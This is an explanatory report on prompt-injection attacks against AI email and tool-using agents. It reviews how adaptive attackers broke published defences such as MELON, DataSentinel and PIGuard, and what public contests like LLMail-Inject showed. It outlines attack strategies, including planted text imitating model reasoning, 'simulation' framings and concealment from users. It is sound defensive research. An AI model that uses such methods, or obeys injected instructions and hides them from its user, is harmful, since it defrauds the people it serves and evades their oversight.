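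An attacker reading someone else's log benefits most from finding an attack that succeeded against the same agent. If the operator has changed nothing, copying that attack may work about two times in three. An attack that succeeded against an agent built on a different model is much less useful on average, but it could be just as useful if the two models share the weakness. An attacker who doesn't know which model the charity uses can try several of the recorded attacks.

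These rates apply to messages that had already worked once. Copying a failed message would probably succeed much less often, since an attacker with a log of failures has to work out what to change.

Some weaknesses that a log reveals are easy for the operator to fix. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main document over later additions that contradicted it. Attackers with full access to their own history then won 70 of 270 battles instead of 110. In two scenarios where they had relied on false claims of authority, their wins fell from 23 of 90 to none. In the password scenario, they won 18 of 45 both before and after the change.

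### Carrying lessons to a new target

Experiments that replay exact messages probably underestimate what an attacker can gain from another system's record, because a real attacker can adapt the messages. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an automated attacker that turns its experience into written notes. Each note describes a general approach, the tasks and models it suits, and the circumstances in which it fails. Before attacking, it selects the most relevant notes. It also learns from other tasks on the same target.

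The experiment tested the attacker on four models that it hadn't attacked while compiling the notes, with 21 scenarios and up to ten attempts at each. An attacker that also had the notes and the lessons from other tasks broke a share of scenarios 18–20 percentage points higher than one that could see only its own history on the current scenario. An attacker's own record and other people's records can therefore each help it succeed.

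The notes also helped attackers that hadn't written them. Wang and colleagues gave them to a simpler attack program that used a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its success rate against GPT-4o mini, an older model, rose from 14% to 52%. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing an attacker who obtains someone else's notes. In the main tests, though, attacks with notes succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only one of 21 scenarios in one collection and one of 30 in another.

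*Genesis* (2025) similarly found that a library of strategies built against one web-browsing agent remained highly effective when the agent used a different language model. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an attacker that learned which instructions to combine kept 86–98% of its success when moved between two older open models. These results are much higher than the 11.8% for replayed messages, probably because a general approach transfers between models better than exact wording does. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to compare the numbers directly.

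An old agent may be especially vulnerable to what attackers learn from attacking a newer one. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. If the charity keeps using an old model, its agent may become easier to attack as people practise on that model's successors, even if nobody has attacked the charity before.

### From one attacker's history to a crowd's

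In Jain and colleagues' control, each attacker read only its own history. A crowd's record contains more ideas, but also more repetition and more attempts by people with different aims. The attempts may be out of order, and a reader won't know what each person was trying to test. None of these experiments compared forty people who could read a shared page with forty who couldn't.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) offers some evidence about human attackers, from a large set of attacks that players made on one another's AI defences. Many players whose defences had failed used the same attack on someone else, often within hours. Attack texts that a player had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successes. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, which implies about 5% for all other attacks.

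This threefold difference doesn't measure the effect of seeing an attack, because players chose which attacks to reuse and could copy the ones that had just worked on them. Reuse was also concentrated among players who were already attacking actively, not among newcomers. A public record may therefore help the charity's most persistent attackers more than it helps a stranger who visits the page once.

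## Tests in which attackers know how the defence works

A long enough record of attempts reveals how a defence works. Researchers can skip that stage by giving the attacker the design at the start, following Kerckhoffs's principle. They have done this to dozens of published defences, and most were far weaker than their inventors had reported.

### Image defences that failed twice

Adversarial examples are slightly altered pictures that fool an image classifier. An attacker with full access to the classifier usually finds them by calculating how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely, altering the picture slightly in that way, and repeating. By 2018, researchers had published many defences that seemed to stop this attack.

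*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all supposed to withstand attackers who knew everything about them. Seven worked by disrupting the calculation that attackers normally use to find pictures that fool a classifier. Some included a step for which the calculation gave no useful answer, some added randomness, and some passed the picture through so many stages that the numbers became too large or too small to use. Pictures that could fool the classifier still existed, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual method. Athalye and colleagues repaired the calculation and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, within the limits each defence's inventors had set. Four of the classifiers then labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly.

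One of the other two defences still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. Its inventors kept generating new attacks against the classifier while they trained it, instead of using a fixed collection of attacks.

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences that their inventors had tested with attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper's four researchers still got past all 13 of the newer defences they chose. Many inventors had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence but had not adapted it to their own. The researchers' attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. All the inventors who replied accepted the results.

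Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence has spoiled the attack's calculation, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still spoil the calculation.

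### Why a fixed list of attacks goes out of date

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences with static attacks. A popular source is AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and similar jobs while reading planted text. Its static attacks worked on the models available at the time. Developers have since been able to read these attacks, train models to resist them and build filters that recognise their typical phrases, which a new attacker has no reason to use.

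In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded in none of their scenarios, but an automated attacker that could revise its text succeeded in 75%. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have scored perfectly on the static test.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 defences of four kinds:

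- **Instructions.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds wording that a program has tuned to resist jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to look for attacks.
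- **Secrets.** DataSentinel and MELON rely on something that the attacker is not supposed to know.

The researchers matched each defence with the attackers they thought most likely to beat it. One was a language model that improved by trial and error and could read the methods section of the defence's paper. Another was a search program that kept a collection of promising texts, used one language model to rewrite them and used a second to score the results. It had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Human contestants also attacked several of the defences. A fourth method, which calculated changes to the text much as the image attacks did, was unreliable, and the researchers used it only on RPO.

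The table shows results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search column gives the share of scenarios broken within 800 tries.

| Defence | Static attack | Search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
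| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The defences that depended on training did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search reached 96%. The trial-and-error attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and in 98% of cases against RPO. For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero.

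The search did better than the static attack partly because it got hundreds of tries per scenario instead of one. But it rarely needed that many. In the scenarios it broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was 14 against Spotlighting, 20 against MELON and 46 against PIGuard, compared with 13 when there was no defence.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps with weaker attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack on each of several defences with the best attack that could revise its text. On a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues got past eight prompt injection defences, each more than half the time.

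The exact rates are specific to 2025 models, and even among those, the choice of model could matter as much as an added defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against undefended GPT-5 Mini, about the same as against Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, the strongest filter.

### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered Nasr and colleagues' contest for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but the organisers didn't tell them which defences might be in place. Of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both the contestants and the search attacked, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one contestant succeeded on every one.

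The group's advantage probably came largely from its size and variety. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results also varied a lot from run to run, but it ran only once per case, so several independent runs might have closed much of the gap.

The success rate for individual submissions, however, was between 0.0% and 2.4% in the challenge with MELON, depending on the model.

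Contest averages can also give a misleading comparison of defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. PromptGuard is a filter that only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or people sent the version with the filter more copies of an attack they already knew would work.

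### A secret that the attacker doesn't need

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate language model a random string and asks it to repeat the string while ignoring the text that follows, such as an incoming email. If the model fails to repeat the string, the email probably contained an instruction that distracted it. The researchers trained this model to be unusually easy to distract, so that it would react to subtler attacks. They assumed that attackers would know everything except the random string. In their tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks, raised almost no false alarms and did well against three attacks designed to evade it.

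Three months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, described an attack that needed no special access or automated search. Defences of this type detected it as rarely as 1.5% of the time, and it got the main model to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 88% of cases. The detection model reads the secret string and the attacker's text together, so the text can influence what the model does with the string even though the attacker has never seen it. Making the detection model easier to distract also made this attack easier.

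*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* sets two conditions for keeping part of a defence secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. DataSentinel's random string can meet both conditions and still fail, because an attacker can succeed without learning it. Generating a new string for every message would protect a secret that leaks a little with each answer, but it doesn't stop this attack.

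Nasr and colleagues found another way past DataSentinel. Their trial-and-error attacker got the main model to do a different task from the one its user had asked for, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Liu and colleagues had themselves reported that DataSentinel was less effective when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's.

### What hiding MELON's design was worth

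MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with a neutral request, such as one for a summary, in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the outside text probably prompted it, and MELON stops the agent. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the defence mainly on four static attacks, which succeeded on average 0.24% of the time on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

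The operator can easily change the neutral request. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives, and the success rate of their strongest attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. But every version compares two runs in the same way, so a text that has different effects in the two runs may get past all of them.

Zhu and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee for a version of MELON that averages the scores from many neutral requests. Suppose attacks score 0.7 on average and MELON raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. With 100 requests, their formula puts the chance of missing an attack at no more than about 0.03%, provided the scores are independent. But the guarantee holds only if attacks average more than 0.5. If an attacker writes a text that averages 0.3, then by the same mathematics MELON will almost certainly miss it, and adding more requests makes a miss even more likely.

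Nasr and colleagues ran their attack search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 80 scenarios. The search succeeded in 76% of them (about 61) without any information about the defence, and in 95% (about 76) when it was given MELON's paper and implementation.

The search broke every scenario on the same model without a defence, so MELON protected about 24% of scenarios when its design was secret and 5% when it wasn't. Secrecy therefore provided about four-fifths of MELON's protection, but even with the design secret, a persistent attacker could usually fool the agent.

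The 19-percentage-point difference comes from one defence on one model, and the search's results varied between runs, so it shouldn't be treated as the general value of secrecy. Both versions of the attacker also had hundreds of tries and could read the agent's output, which Zhu and colleagues had assumed attackers couldn't see. An attacker with three tries and no view of the output is much less likely to get past an unknown defence by luck, so secrecy might help more against them. The informed attacker received both the general design and the exact implementation, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. The comparison also didn't test the value of hiding earlier attempts.

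*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker with even less information. The attacker had information about the broad types of published defence but not about which one it faced, and its only feedback was how many times each text worked. PIGuard had stopped every static attack on GPT-4o mini, but this attacker reached a 28% success rate. Hiding the choice of defence is therefore not enough to protect a weak one, although 28% is well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues' attackers reached with more feedback.

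### How to run a sound test

Testers first need to say what the attacker knows, because "full knowledge" can mean access to the design, the filter's exact scores or the model's internal numbers. For example, *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that tries to work out what caused each of an agent's actions, specifies an attacker who has a written description of the defence and a summary of which actions it blocked, but can't see inside the model. Testers should also keep their attacks within the limits that the defence's inventors set, or say clearly that they have gone beyond them.

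The budget should be large enough that increasing it makes little difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises doubling the effort and checking whether the success rate still rises. Nasr and colleagues' search mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 tries, so a test that stopped at ten would have missed much of what the search found. Testers should publish the success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries as well as the final figure, because some defenders face more persistent attackers than others.

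The researchers who broke the 13 image defences tailored their attacks by working out which part each defence relied on most, then targeting that part. No single attack would have broken all 13, and they believed that nobody could automate this process. Language models have since made it much easier, because a program can read a paper and suggest weaknesses, but the human contestants still found attacks that Nasr and colleagues' search missed.

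The tasks should resemble what people ask agents to do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to deal with whatever a message said. Many real requests are this open, so a test in which every user specifies the exact payment and recipient will make the agent look safer than it is.

Automated scoring can count failed attacks as successes and reject attacks that worked. Against StruQ, the trial-and-error attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without really defeating the defence. In the human contest, judges also had to review submissions that the scoring program might have wrongly rejected. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

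Every test should also report how the defence affects legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI and PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. With GPT-4o, MELON stopped nine legitimate tasks (9.28%). Zhu and colleagues argue that these nine were genuine risks, because in each case the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source without checking them. That is reasonable, but the defence would still block legitimate work at a charity whose trustees email their agent a list of jobs.

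Finally, other people need enough material to repeat the test. Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to rebuild the nine image defences as to attack them. Kurakin and colleagues found it hard to compare their attacks with earlier ones because few researchers had released working code. Inventors can make outside tests much easier by releasing theirs. Progent, which limits an agent's actions to those the user's request calls for, is open source. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), LaunchSafe Research describes rebuilding the Progent inventors' test on a single graphics processor and aiming a new attack at the one part of Progent that uses a language model.

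### Why a failed attack proves little

When a test finds no successful attack, the result alone can't show whether the defence is strong or the test missed a way past it. Inventors find this especially hard to judge because they have spent months thinking about why their defence should work.

Kurakin and colleagues' comparison shows how much a test's result depends on the attacker. They ran an existing public attack on the same 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, and it broke two. One of their own attacks broke six with only 25 tries per scenario. A tester who had only the public attack would have missed at least two-thirds of the scenarios that could be broken with modest effort.

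A few checks can reveal a weak test. The attack should work on the same agent with the defence switched off, and on a defence that other researchers have already broken. More tries should produce more successes, and an attacker who knows the design should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If any of these checks fails, the attack probably needs more work. If the attack passes them all, a good result for the defence is more believable, but an attack that nobody has thought of could still succeed.

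### Are these tests too harsh?

The 90% figure greatly overstates the chance that the next malicious email will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could work at all, not how much effort it took to break. Few people would make hundreds of attempts against a small charity's email agent. The researchers also gave their search the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending emails would not see.

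Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if a day's work on ordinary rented hardware can break it. Their figures for the number of tries are more persuasive. On most defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the scenarios that the search broke took it about 30 tries or fewer. One skilled attacker can also share a working attack with people who have no budget. Ma and colleagues object to tests like this one for a different reason. They argue that attacks with full knowledge and human guidance are valuable as a worst case but hard for others to reproduce or run on a large scale, so they built a cheaper automated attacker.

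A defence that attackers can break may still be worth having if it slows them down. Suppose each try carries a 2% chance that someone at the charity notices the attacker. With no defence, the search needed a median of 13 tries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would give the attacker a 77% chance of going unnoticed. With PIGuard it needed 46, which would cut that chance to 39%. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for stopping unskilled attackers.

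Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much ordinary work the filter prevents. PIGuard gave the most protection of any filter but also stopped the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. PromptGuard reduced ordinary task completion by only two percentage points and raised the median number of tries an attack needed from 13 to 21. For the charity, a filter like PromptGuard seems reasonable as long as nobody relaxes the rule about phoning suppliers because of it.

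### Newer defences and outside retests

In 2026, more researchers have been testing their defences against attackers who know how the defences work. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called ShadowMem. It uses a small language model to record details that might matter for security, such as a confidential file or an unfamiliar recipient, and to check each action against that record before the agent takes it. In the main test, a malicious user split a harmful job into steps that each looked innocent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as the attacker learned more about the defence.

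| What the attacker had | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of ShadowMem | 8.3% |
| Its design and instructions | 12.5% |
| Also its reasons for refusing | 16.7% |
| Also its notes | 25.0% |

Each of these percentages matches a whole number of successes out of 24, so the test may have included only 24 attacks. If so, the rise from 8.3% to 12.5% represents one extra success, and the full range is two to six successes.

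The attacking program also changed between the second row and the third. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues showed the reasons and notes to the original program, its success rate stayed at 12.5%. Only a stronger program, built on GPT-5.5, made good use of them. In a successful attack, it supplied an innocent explanation for each fact that ShadowMem would record, and ShadowMem could not check those explanations the way the charity does by phoning the supplier.

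These are the inventors' own results. The paper appeared at a conference in mid-November 2026, so outsiders have had only a few weeks to attack ShadowMem.

Outside researchers have tested older defences more, often while proposing a rival. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested MELON against an attack that plants several texts during a long task, without telling the attacker about the defence. The attack never succeeded on GPT-4o mini, but it succeeded 58.9% of the time on an open Qwen3 model and 78.6% on Llama 3.3. Even static attacks did much better against MELON on Llama 3.3 than Zhu and colleagues had reported. With AgentDojo's strongest static attack, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate under 1%, Nasr and colleagues 23%, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues 57.1%. The three groups used different sets of scenarios, which may explain some of the difference, and rivals have little reason to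 spend time making a competing defence work well. Nasr and colleagues' figure is the most useful of the three because their paper wasn't promoting a competing product.

Progent has done better under outside testing. Ma and colleagues tested it with their automated attacker, which had no information about which defence was in use. Five defences had stopped nearly all static attacks on GPT-4o mini, and the automated attacker weakened all of them except Progent. Progent's inventors had earlier reported that attacks designed to exploit the part that writes its rules succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the team's attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

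*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another defence that held. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model under nine arrangements, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary software to check each reply before sending it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, that would put the success rate below about 0.02% per attempt, though only for the kinds of attack this attacker could produce. Such a check requires the defender to know in advance exactly what to block, which is easy when the secret is a password but much harder when an agent has to send some payments and refuse others.

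## Public contests with hundreds of thousands of attempts

People in Nasr and colleagues' contest succeeded in cases where the automated search failed, although automated attackers are cheap to run. Larger public contests are closer to the charity's situation, because hundreds of strangers choose their own methods and keep trying for weeks.

Early contests mostly involved guarding a secret. In 2024, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) held a capture-the-flag contest in which people could write both defences and attacks. Each defence had to stop a language model from revealing a string of letters and numbers hidden in its instructions. The contest collected about 137,000 attacks, according to *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025).

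In March 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan started a month-long contest to attack AI agents that used simulated tools. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Just over 62,000 of the attempts, about 3.4%, worked. Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation in the contest. Instructions planted in outside material worked nearly five times as often as direct requests to the agent.

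### An email agent with published defences

LLMail-Inject, a contest that researchers mainly from Microsoft ran between December 2024 and April 2025, tested defences as well as models. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, attacking a simulated agent by sending it emails. A simulated user asked the agent to summarise the inbox or answer a question about it, and the attacker's email had to make the agent send a message the user had not asked for.

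The contest had four levels. The inbox held two emails on the first level and ten on the second. On the third and fourth levels, the agent searched for emails about a topic, so the attacker also had to write an email that the search would find. On the fourth level, the agent's message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email. Each combination of level, model and defence was a separate challenge, and the first phase had 40 of them.

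The organisers told participants how each level worked, what counted as success and how the defences operated, with links to published descriptions. They withheld the agent's instructions, the exact markers around outside text and the name of the email tool, which included a random ending to prevent guessing. Participants also never saw what the agent wrote. After each submission they got a set of yes-or-no answers:

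- whether the agent's search had found the email
- whether the email had escaped detection
- whether the agent had used its email tool
- whether the agent's message had the right address
- whether it had the right content

This feedback let attackers work on one problem at a time, even though they couldn't see the agent's replies. But one of the top teams in the second phase described the missing replies as a major obstacle that forced it into extensive trial and error. Its first breakthrough was always finding an email that reliably made the agent use the tool.

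The scoring rules discouraged teams from helping each other. A challenge lost 15% of its value each time another team solved it, including for teams that had already solved it. After ten solutions, it was worth less than a quarter of its value after one. A leaderboard showed how many teams had solved each challenge, so everyone could see which ones were possible, but a team that explained its method would have lowered its own score. The charity's strangers have no such reason to keep their methods secret, and the charity's page would publish them anyway.

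### Which defences cost attackers most

Participants made 370,724 submissions in the first phase, and about 3,000 (0.8%) met every goal. About 21,400 others made the agent send exactly the right message but set off a detector. Nearly 12% of the emails that detectors caught produced the right message, compared with under 2% of those that escaped detection. Changes that made an email look innocent often made it less effective, so attackers had to balance avoiding detection against controlling the agent.

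The organisers tested three kinds of detector. One was a text classifier that Microsoft sells for detecting injections. Another, TaskTracker, checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed the model's task. The third was a judge, a general language model told to read each email and flag injections. The table also includes spotlighting, which marks outside text but doesn't block anything. The teams column covers the fourth level with GPT-4o mini as the agent, and the failed attempts column covers all four levels.

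| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average failed attempts before a team's first success | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All together | 17% | – | 10% |

On average, attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat the judge as to beat the text classifier. These averages leave out teams that gave up. The standard deviation for the judge was 948 attempts, nearly twice the average, so a few teams probably made thousands of attempts and a typical successful team made far fewer. Teams had also often practised on another challenge first.

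Part of the judge's advantage may come from flagging messages more readily. The last column shows how each defence handled 1,000 real work emails from the archive of Enron, a former energy company. The text classifier blocked none, and the judge blocked one in 20. With every defence switched on, the charity might lose one genuine message in ten, which Abdelnabi and colleagues agree is too many for everyday use.

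The judge's results also show that a high detection rate may not stop a persistent attacker, since someone who can send 500 emails needs only one that the judge misses. The judge recognised 99.4% of the first-phase emails that had made the agent use its tool, while the text classifier recognised about 60%. Yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat the judge on the fourth level succeeded.

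Combining the defences helped, but less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. If success against one defence had been unrelated to success against another, only about 4% of teams would have beaten all four, but 17% did. Some teams were better than others, and two of the top teams reported that emails that got past the judge usually got past the other detectors too. For the charity, this means a weaker filter may add little if it misses the same messages as a stronger one.

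### What the defenders changed for the second phase

The organisers then used the record of first-phase attacks to strengthen the defences. They gave a language model the emails that had fooled the judge and asked it to write better instructions for the judge. They updated the text classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models and added warnings and markers to the agent's instructions. They also removed special formatting codes from incoming emails, because many successful attackers had used them to imitate the start of a new request.

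The most unusual addition was a blocklist of earlier attacks that also covered paraphrases. One leading team had shown why this might be useful by having a language model reword an email that already worked. The team estimated that, with good instructions, about one in every 10 to 15 versions got through, compared with fewer than one in 100 among all submissions. This suggests that having one working attack makes the next one far easier to find.

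An ordinary blocklist stops only exact copies, so an attacker can defeat it by changing a word. The organisers' version compared meanings, using a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If a sentence in a new email was too close in meaning to one from a successful attack, the defence blocked the email.

Using the same distance limit for every sentence would be too strict for some and too loose for others. The organisers therefore gave each blocked sentence its own limit:

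1. GPT-4o mini wrote several paraphrases of the sentence.

2. The program measured the distance between each paraphrase and the original.

3. The largest of these distances became the limit for that sentence.

If the same model writes one more paraphrase in the same way, the new one is no more likely than any of the others to be the furthest from the original. With 19 earlier paraphrases, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the furthest and escaping the blocklist. This guarantee covers only rewordings by that model, not an attacker who deliberately writes something the model wouldn't or who has a new idea. This kind of blocklist could also stop honest emails, because many of the attacks read like ordinary office requests.

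### Why the improvement is hard to explain

The second phase ran for five weeks with 218 additional participants, who made 90,916 submissions. Nobody beat GPT-4o mini when it had every defence, whereas about one team in six had done so on the fourth level in the first phase. Some teams still beat Phi-3, an older and weaker open model. On the leaderboard for the two-email level, 23 teams beat the text classifier on Phi-3, six beat the judge and three beat the full set of defences.

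Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't tell how much each change contributed, because they made all of them at once. The contest had changed too, with about a third as many participants and a quarter as many submissions as in the first phase. The organisers dropped the two levels that involved searching the inbox and kept the two-email level, where attackers of GPT-4o mini had done worst in the first phase. Attackers would probably have succeeded somewhat less often even if the defences had stayed the same.

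Changes in detection rates between the two phases are better evidence that the attackers changed. The original text classifier detected 60% of the first-phase emails that had made the agent use its tool, but only 42% of those from the second phase. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, while that of the original version of TaskTracker rose from 76% to 90%. The blocklist and other filters may have pushed attackers towards more natural wording, which hid the attack from the classifier, which examined the text, but not from TaskTracker, which examined the text's effect on the model.

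### Thirteen models with their filters switched off

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first held in late 2025, compared the models themselves, so the organisers asked model developers to switch off any separate filters. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen.

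Attackers knew more here than in LLMail-Inject. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, they knew the exact action they had to cause, and they saw the agent's response. They could also try an attack privately before asking for a verdict, and they asked for one in only 67,634 cases. Counting only those cases would raise the success rate from 3.2% to 12.8% for the same models.

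According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test, but attacks on it succeeded 4.8% of the time.

These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because in most scenarios a success also required the agent to hide the attack from its user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in roughly half of those. Judging by the figures, Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported success rate. Hiding the attack gives the attacker more time, but if the charity's agent has already paid a false invoice, admitting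 it may not bring the money back.

The rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios attackers broke. Participants broke 13 of the 37 main scenarios on Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the formula for repeated tries would predict about 30 broken scenarios. As in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5, the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. An agent can therefore be much safer or much less safe than the average suggests, depending on its job.

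### Why successes kept coming

For every model, total successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The line would have flattened if participants had run out of ideas, or curved upwards if the whole crowd had steadily become better at attacking. Neither happened much, so a defender couldn't expect successful attacks to become rare after the first few thousand attempts.

A straight line doesn't prove that nobody was learning. The second of the two main waves introduced new scenarios, so attackers who had mastered the old ones had to start on unfamiliar ones. The total also included repeated successes in scenarios that someone had already broken. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but counted a copy with one changed word as a new attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that a larger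 collection of attacks may contain the same attack repeated, which is a good reason not to count each of the 8,648 successes as a separate weakness.

The lines for several models also had steeper stretches. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, these coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked widely. The most successful family of attacks contained 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls.

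That result is worrying because it shows that an attacker may need to do little work to move from one target to another. It doesn't mean that one text worked in all 21 scenarios, or that the family beat all nine models in each of them. One participant wrote all 63 texts. Someone with access to that person's record could have used the template immediately, but the contest shows only how its author used it.

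Knowing the general type of a successful attack was much less useful. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as claiming authority or inventing an emergency, and 24 of these succeeded between 3.0% and 4.3% of the time. Participants typically combined about four strategies per attempt, which makes the differences between strategies look smaller than they are. Even so, the details of an attack probably mattered more than its category. A public record of the full texts would therefore help an attacker more than a report that only describes the methods.

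The top-ranked strategy was to plant text that imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI later trained its models against attacks that included a technique of the same name. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, that technique's success rate in OpenAI's tests fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants in a new contest would probably switch to other techniques.

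### Who enters, and what they try

People choose whether to enter a contest, so participants aren't a random sample of attackers. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's result can depend heavily on whether a few of them targeted it. Most models there attracted between 130 and 160 people, and the organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, which makes the ranking of models more believable. But the number of attackers is a poor guide to their skill. One of the top teams in LLMail-Inject's second phase had missed the first phase and had only six days to compete.

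Prizes affect what people try. The Arena offered $40,000 in total, or about $86 per participant and 15 cents per attempt. Criminals who expected to steal thousands of pounds from a charity might work harder, but they would also worry about getting caught. LLMail-Inject didn't penalise failed attempts. Gray Swan's contest in early 2025 had prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first, which rewarded both finding new attacks and using old ones as widely as possible.

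Participants who reuse their own or other people's attacks can also make a model look less secure than it would have at the start of a contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the early 2025 contest late, and the organisers warned that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. By then, participants had spent weeks learning what worked on other models. An agent that goes online today faces much the same situation, but the late start makes o3 hard to compare with models that were included from the first day.

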